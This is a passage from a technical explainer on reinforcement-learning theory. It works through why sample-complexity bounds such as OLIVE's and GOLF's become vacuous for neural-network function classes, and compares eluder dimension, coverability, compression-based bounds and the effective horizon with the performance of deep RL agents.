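Because the objective has no constraints, a designer can optimize it with the gradient methods already used to train neural networks. The exact maximum can still be hard to find, and the theoretical guarantee assumes that the agent finds it. In simulated robot tasks with sparse rewards, model-based and model-free versions of the algorithm outperformed the standard methods they were built from.

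*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to language models that learn from human choices between pairs of responses. A common method, direct preference optimisation, raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The exploratory version adds a term that lowers the probability of responses drawn from a reference model. The model's probabilities also encode its value estimates, so giving ordinary responses a low probability amounts to predicting that better ones exist. The added term therefore serves the same purpose as V_f(x₁). In a preliminary evaluation, the new method needed less preference data than versions without exploration.

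Computation is also the bottleneck in reinforcement learning with language models. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) study algorithms that can use a pretrained language model only by sampling from it and reading its probabilities. They prove that such an algorithm can't be fast unless the pretrained model already gives good responses a reasonable probability, even when a little feedback would be enough to identify those responses.

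## Where the bounds become vacuous for large function classes

A bound is vacuous if it guarantees no more than we already know. Total reward lies between 0 and 1, so a bound that allows a loss of 1 or more compared with the best policy is vacuous. OLIVE's bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates N, but for a neural network log N is in the millions. The structural term, such as the Bellman rank or the eluder dimension, can also make a bound vacuous, because some measures of structure are exponentially large even for tiny networks.

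### A network with a million weights

Suppose M = 10, H = 20, K = 4 and ε = 0.1, and the candidates are all the settings of a network with a million 32-bit weights. Then N is 2^32,000,000 and ln N is about 22 million. Without constants and smaller logarithmic factors, OLIVE's bound is

M²H³K · ln N / ε² = 100 × 8,000 × 4 × 22,000,000 / 0.01 ≈ 7 × 10^15 episodes

A simulator that ran a million episodes per second would need over 200 years.

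We can also fix the number of episodes and solve for ε. After a million episodes, the upper bound on the agent's loss is about 8,400, which is vacuous because the loss cannot exceed 1. The bound stays vacuous until about 7 × 10^13 episodes. With a billion episodes and ε = 0.1, it would cover a class of only about 23 functions.

Steier recommends splitting such a bound into its factors to find which one makes it vacuous. The largest by far is ln N, which has little to do with exploration. Even if all the data came from a fixed source, as in supervised learning, estimating one average per candidate to within 0.1 would take about 1.1 billion observations by the formula in the first section. A better exploration algorithm can therefore lower the bound only so far. With a Bellman eluder dimension of 10, GOLF's bound is still about 9 × 10^12 episodes.

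### Small classes do not need elimination

For N = 1,000, ln N is only 6.9, and the same formula gives about two billion episodes. But the formula omits the constants in the main theorem of Jiang and colleagues. With δ = 0.05 and ζ = 2√M, each elimination batch has about 147 billion episodes, and the ellipsoid argument allows up to 3,949 failed rounds, for a total of about 6 × 10^14 episodes. Every failed round eliminates at least one candidate, so at most 999 rounds can fail, but this only lowers the total to about 1.5 × 10^14.

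A much simpler method is to run each candidate's greedy policy for about 2,120 episodes and keep the one with the highest average reward. This measures all 1,000 policies to within 0.05, so the chosen policy is within 0.1 of the best of them, which is optimal if the class contains Q⋆. The method takes about two million episodes in total and works for any Bellman rank.

| Candidates | OLIVE, without constants | OLIVE, with constants | Testing every policy |
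|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 × 10^9 | 6 × 10^14 | 2 × 10^6 |
| 1,000,000 | 4 × 10^9 | 8 × 10^14 | 4 × 10^9 |
| 2^64 (two 32-bit weights) | 1 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^23 |
| 2^32,000,000 (a million weights) | 7 × 10^15 | 6 × 10^20 | More than 10^9,000,000 |

With the constants included, elimination needs fewer episodes than the other method only if there are more than about 190 billion candidates, where both methods need about 10^15 episodes. A tighter proof would reduce the constants, but even with no constants, the two methods need the same number of episodes at about three million candidates. Elimination therefore helps only for huge classes, and in a class as large as a modern network's, the logarithm of the number of candidates is itself enormous.

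### Why other measures of size do not help

Counting every setting of the weights overstates the size of the class, since many settings give almost the same function. The covering number avoids this double counting, but its logarithm still grows in proportion to the number of weights. If 1,000 grid points per weight were enough, each weight would contribute 6.9 to the logarithm instead of 22.2, and OLIVE's bound would fall only from 7 × 10^15 to 2 × 10^15. A deep network may well need a finer grid, because later layers can amplify a small change in an early layer's weights.

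The Natarajan dimension and pseudo-dimension, which replace log N for infinite classes, also tend to grow with the number of weights. If their sum were only one million, the bound, including its extra factor of K, would be about 10^15 episodes. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) point out in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension and Rademacher complexity also scale with the number of parameters and often give trivial bounds for modern language models.

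All these measures describe what the class could represent, although the function that training finds may be much simpler. Zhu, Alur and Kang therefore count only the bits needed to store the final result. They study language models fine-tuned on problems whose answers a program can check. If the compressed change to the model takes C bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ its average reward on new problems is at most

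(1 + √(1/n)) · √( (C · ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) )

below its average on the m training problems, with n answers per problem and rewards between 0 and 1. With 10,000 problems, 100 answers each and δ = 0.05, a change of 100 bits gives a gap of at most 0.07. A change of 32 million bits gives a vacuous 37.

The bound does not depend on how training found the model. Zhu, Alur and Kang first train a teacher model with many adjustable parameters, then train a student to imitate it by adjusting very few numbers, which they then round off. The students keep 84–97% of the performance of standard fine-tuning, and their changes are on average 14,796 times more compressible than the teachers'. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy is within 6–11% of the measured accuracy. These are the first non-vacuous bounds for this kind of training at the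 billion-parameter scale.

This result does not carry over directly to OLIVE, which relies on accurate estimates for every candidate, including those it never follows. The result also only certifies a finished model on problems from a fixed source, and does not bound how many episodes the search takes or how far the model is from the best possible one.

Other recent work also certifies trained agents. According to *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025), earlier PAC-Bayesian bounds were numerically vacuous for long-horizon tasks, and no practical algorithm had used non-vacuous ones to monitor an agent's performance during training. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) computes its certificates from separate validation data.

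### One neuron can have an exponential eluder dimension

A class with few weights can still have a vacuous bound if the structural term is large. The standard example is a single ReLU neuron, which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant if the result is positive, and zero otherwise. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, prove that with d inputs its eluder dimension at scale ε is at least

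(R / (4ε))^(d/2)

where R limits the size of the weights and ε is less than R/4. For d = 100, R = 2 and ε = 0.1, this is about 9 × 10^34. The neuron has only 101 adjustable numbers, so with 32 bits each, ln N is only about 2,200.

The proof extends the example of searching for a prize among closed boxes. The weights can make the neuron output zero everywhere on a sphere except in a small cap around one point. A high-dimensional sphere has room for exponentially many such caps, none of which contains the centre of another. If the agent has observed zero at every centre but one, the neuron could still be active at the last. This is true whichever centre is left until last, so choosing the points in a cleverer order would not help.

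This argument depends on the flat part of the ReLU. With a leaky ReLU, whose slope is never zero, the eluder dimension stays small. However, a two-layer network can combine a few leaky units into an ordinary ReLU, so the exponential bound applies again.

Some classes of nonlinear functions have a small eluder dimension. Li and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which multiply together a chosen subset of d inputs, each of them 1 or −1. Writing these functions as increasing transformations of weighted sums takes at least 2^(d/2) − 1 features, which is over 10^15 for d = 100. Their eluder dimension is then at most 100, because parities are linear in arithmetic modulo 2 and each new uncertain point must be linearly independent of the earlier ones.

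Dong, Yang and Ma (2021), in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, independently prove that the eluder dimension of a ReLU neuron is exponential. They also show that the problem itself is hard, not just that the measure is weak. In a one-step problem where the action is the input to an unknown ReLU neuron and the reward is its output, any algorithm needs exponentially many attempts in the worst case to find a nearly optimal action, because almost every action earns exactly zero and the agent gets no hint about where to look.

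Optimism can fail even when the problem is easy. Suppose actions are points on the unit sphere in d dimensions, and the true reward is a noiseless linear function of the action. An agent whose class contains only linear functions could identify the reward from d well-chosen actions. Now suppose the class consists of two-layer networks, which can also represent a linear function with a bump somewhere on the sphere. The true reward has no bump, but the optimistic agent keeps trying places where one might be, and each attempt rules out only a tiny share of them. Dong, Yang and Ma prove that the number of attempts it needs is exponential in d.

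The ViOlin algorithm does not use optimism. It trains a model to predict the reward and how the reward changes between nearby actions, then picks the action with the highest predicted reward. The number of attempts it needs depends on the complexity of the model class instead of the number of action dimensions. But ViOlin is only guaranteed to approach a local maximum, an action that small changes cannot improve, which may be much worse than the best action. For tasks with several steps, the proof also requires deterministic transitions and several smoothness conditions.

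Despite these results, the structural term can still be small in problems with a neural network. In the grid world with camera images, for example, the Bellman rank is low because of the environment. The exponential eluder dimension matters when the guarantee depends on the form of the functions instead.

### Coverability

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, propose a structural measure that does not involve value functions at all. Suppose someone who knows the environment chooses one distribution μₕ over state-action pairs for each step, trying to cover everything that any policy might reach. The coverability coefficient is

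C_cov = min over μ₁, …, μ_H of max over π, h, s and a of dₕ^π(s, a) / μₕ(s, a)

where dₕ^π(s, a) is the probability that policy π is in state s and takes action a at step h. If the maximum covers all policies, C_cov depends on the environment alone. Xie and colleagues usually consider only the greedy policies of the function class, which can make it smaller. The agent doesn't need to know the distributions μₕ.

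An equivalent formula is easier to calculate:

C_cov = max over h of Σ over s and a of ( max over π of dₕ^π(s, a) )

At step 2, the commuter has two possible states at the bus stop and one at the station, with two actions in each. She can reach each of the four bus-stop state-action pairs with probability at most 0.5, and each of the two station pairs with probability 1. These maximum probabilities sum to 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4. The sum for step 1 is 2, so C_cov = 4. The distribution that achieves this gives 1/8 to each bus-stop pair and 1/4 to each station pair.

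For the robot in a grid of 100 cells with four actions, C_cov is at most 400, however many images the camera can produce, and even if a television in the kitchen shows one of a million programmes. The robot can't influence the television, but it can choose where to go based on what is on. Different policies can therefore produce different combinations of cell and programme, and the Bellman rank can be enormous. But no policy can make a programme more likely, so for each cell and action, the largest probabilities that any policy can achieve still add up to at most 1 across all programmes. Xie and colleagues prove the general result for any such background noise, and note that both Bellman rank and Bellman eluder dimension can be arbitrarily large in this setting.

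If the class is complete, GOLF's regret is of order

H · √(C_cov · T · log N)

up to logarithmic factors. This is the earlier bound with C_cov in place of the Bellman eluder dimension, and the algorithm is unchanged. The proof treats each state-action pair as new until its probabilities of being visited, summed over all episodes so far, reach C_cov times its share of μₕ. New pairs add at most 2·C_cov to the regret at each step. For the remaining pairs, past data already limit the squared Bellman errors of every surviving candidate, and low coverability prevents later policies from concentrating on pairs that earlier ones rarely visited. The argument needs squared errors, so it doesn't apply to OLIVE's average errors, and Xie and colleagues leave open whether realizability would be enough.

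Coverability does not reduce the log N factor. In a problem with 10 hidden states and four actions, C_cov is at most 40. With H = 20 and ε = 0.1, the factor multiplying log N is 1.6 million episodes, which many simulators could run. Multiplying by ln N for the network with a million weights gives about 4 × 10^13 episodes.

Coverability (C_cov) also gives no useful bound for the neuron problem. A one-step problem with n actions has a coverability of n, which is infinite when the actions are points on a sphere. Coverability is therefore infinite even for linear problems with these actions, which are easy to learn and have a small eluder dimension. In the tree with 30 steps and two actions, C_cov is 2^30, which correctly reflects how hard the tree is to learn. Requiring a distribution to cover only the best policy would be too weak a condition, because every environment has such a distribution,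 including the tree.

Some assumption about value functions also remains necessary. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a lower bound showing that agents given only a class of policies may need more than a polynomial number of episodes, even when coverability is low.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses coverability in its bounds and describes eluder-type measures as sometimes too pessimistic. *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) adopts coverability as its condition for exploration.

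### How well bounds predict deep reinforcement learning

Even a bound that is far too large could be useful if it were larger for harder problems. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, tested whether bounds have this property in 155 deterministic environments: 67 based on Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen benchmark and 33 MiniGrid grid worlds. They listed every state, in some cases tens of millions, to calculate each bound exactly. They also trained two standard deep learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, for five million steps in each environment. Both explore mostly by acting at random. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 environments and DQN in 117.

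The table compares five bounds with the number of steps the algorithms actually needed. The correlation measures how well a bound ranks the environments by difficulty, and the typical error is the median factor by which the bound is wrong.

| Bound, in steps | Correlation, PPO | Typical error, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Typical error, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case: H · K^H / 2 | 0.24 | 7 × 10^10 | 0.15 | 6 × 10^10 |
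| Time for random play to visit every state and action | 0.35 | 6 × 10^6 | 0.27 | 4 × 10^6 |
| Planning window, ignoring later rewards | 0.69 | 110,000 | 0.58 | 80,000 |
| Strategic exploration: states × K × H | 0.26 | 20 | 0.31 | 31 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 | 0.74 | 67 |

The bound for strategic exploration, which belongs to the same tradition as OLIVE, is about the right size but ranks the environments poorly. Laidlaw and colleagues find this unsurprising because the bound describes algorithms that explore deliberately, unlike PPO and DQN.

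Their own measure, the effective horizon, is based on the observation that in 104 of the 155 environments, an agent can act optimally by always choosing the action that would earn the most reward if it acted at random afterwards. PPO solved 80 of those 104 environments but only 15 of the other 51.

At each step of the episode, the algorithm GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy) tries every sequence of the next k actions, continues each one with random actions m times, and fixes the first action of the sequence with the highest average reward. This uses H²·K^k·m steps of experience. Laidlaw and colleagues write this as H²·K^E, where E = k + log_K m, and call the smallest E that works the effective horizon.

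In a tree where only one of the K^H action sequences earns a reward, E is about H, and learning is as hard as in the worst case. If every correct action earns a reward, E is small, because random play after a correct action earns more on average than after a wrong one. E is still small if the agent receives all these rewards at the end. The number of states and the coverability are the same in all three cases, since neither depends on the rewards.

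For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, with three actions, E is at most 10.2. This gives a bound of about 180 million steps, compared with about 10^25 in the worst case. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million steps, so the bound is still over 100 times larger than what either algorithm needed.

The effective horizon also predicts some of the effect of reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to make a task easier. Across 77 modified MiniGrid environments, the correlation between the predicted and actual change was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The planning-window bound had a lower correlation for PPO, at 0.20, but a higher one for DQN, at 0.70.

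None of the five bounds uses Bellman rank or eluder dimension, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about OLIVE and GOLF. It also leaves out generalisation between similar states, which those algorithms were designed for. In a deterministic environment, an agent can memorise a sequence of actions, and the effective horizon does not measure how well it generalises. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends the approach to random transitions, combining random exploration with regression and fitted Q-iteration.

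### Learnability instead of episode counts

Defenders of the bounds usually say they are meant to show which problems are learnable, not to predict how many episodes a particular agent will need. Jiang and colleagues call an algorithm sample-efficient if the number of episodes it needs is polynomial in H, K and M and grows only with a power of log N. Xie and colleagues say the field aims to find the weakest conditions under which learning is possible.

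By this standard, the bounds are informative even when the episode counts they give are impractically large. An agent that acts at random and reuses its episodes needs on the order of K^H·log N/ε² episodes. With four actions, doubling the horizon from 20 to 40 multiplies this number by about 10^12, but OLIVE's bound by only eight. The factor of log N is the same in both, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

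This defence has limits. A polynomial bound proves that a problem is learnable with enough data, but that may be more data than anyone could collect. A vacuous upper bound is also not evidence that a problem is hard. The proven worst cases for ReLU networks don't explain why agents with such networks often learn successfully. Explaining their success would require conditions on the particular environment, which the effective horizon is meant to provide.

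The correlations for PPO and DQN do not refute the defence, because OLIVE's theorem does not apply to those algorithms. A fair test would run OLIVE itself on a large function class, but the computation it requires has prevented this. Jiang and colleagues wrote that they would have to solve this problem before they could evaluate the algorithm empirically.

Testing a robot's finished policy takes less data than these bounds require. About 185 fresh episodes are enough to measure the policy's average reward to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, regardless of how many weights its network has. The test does not measure how much better the best policy would be.
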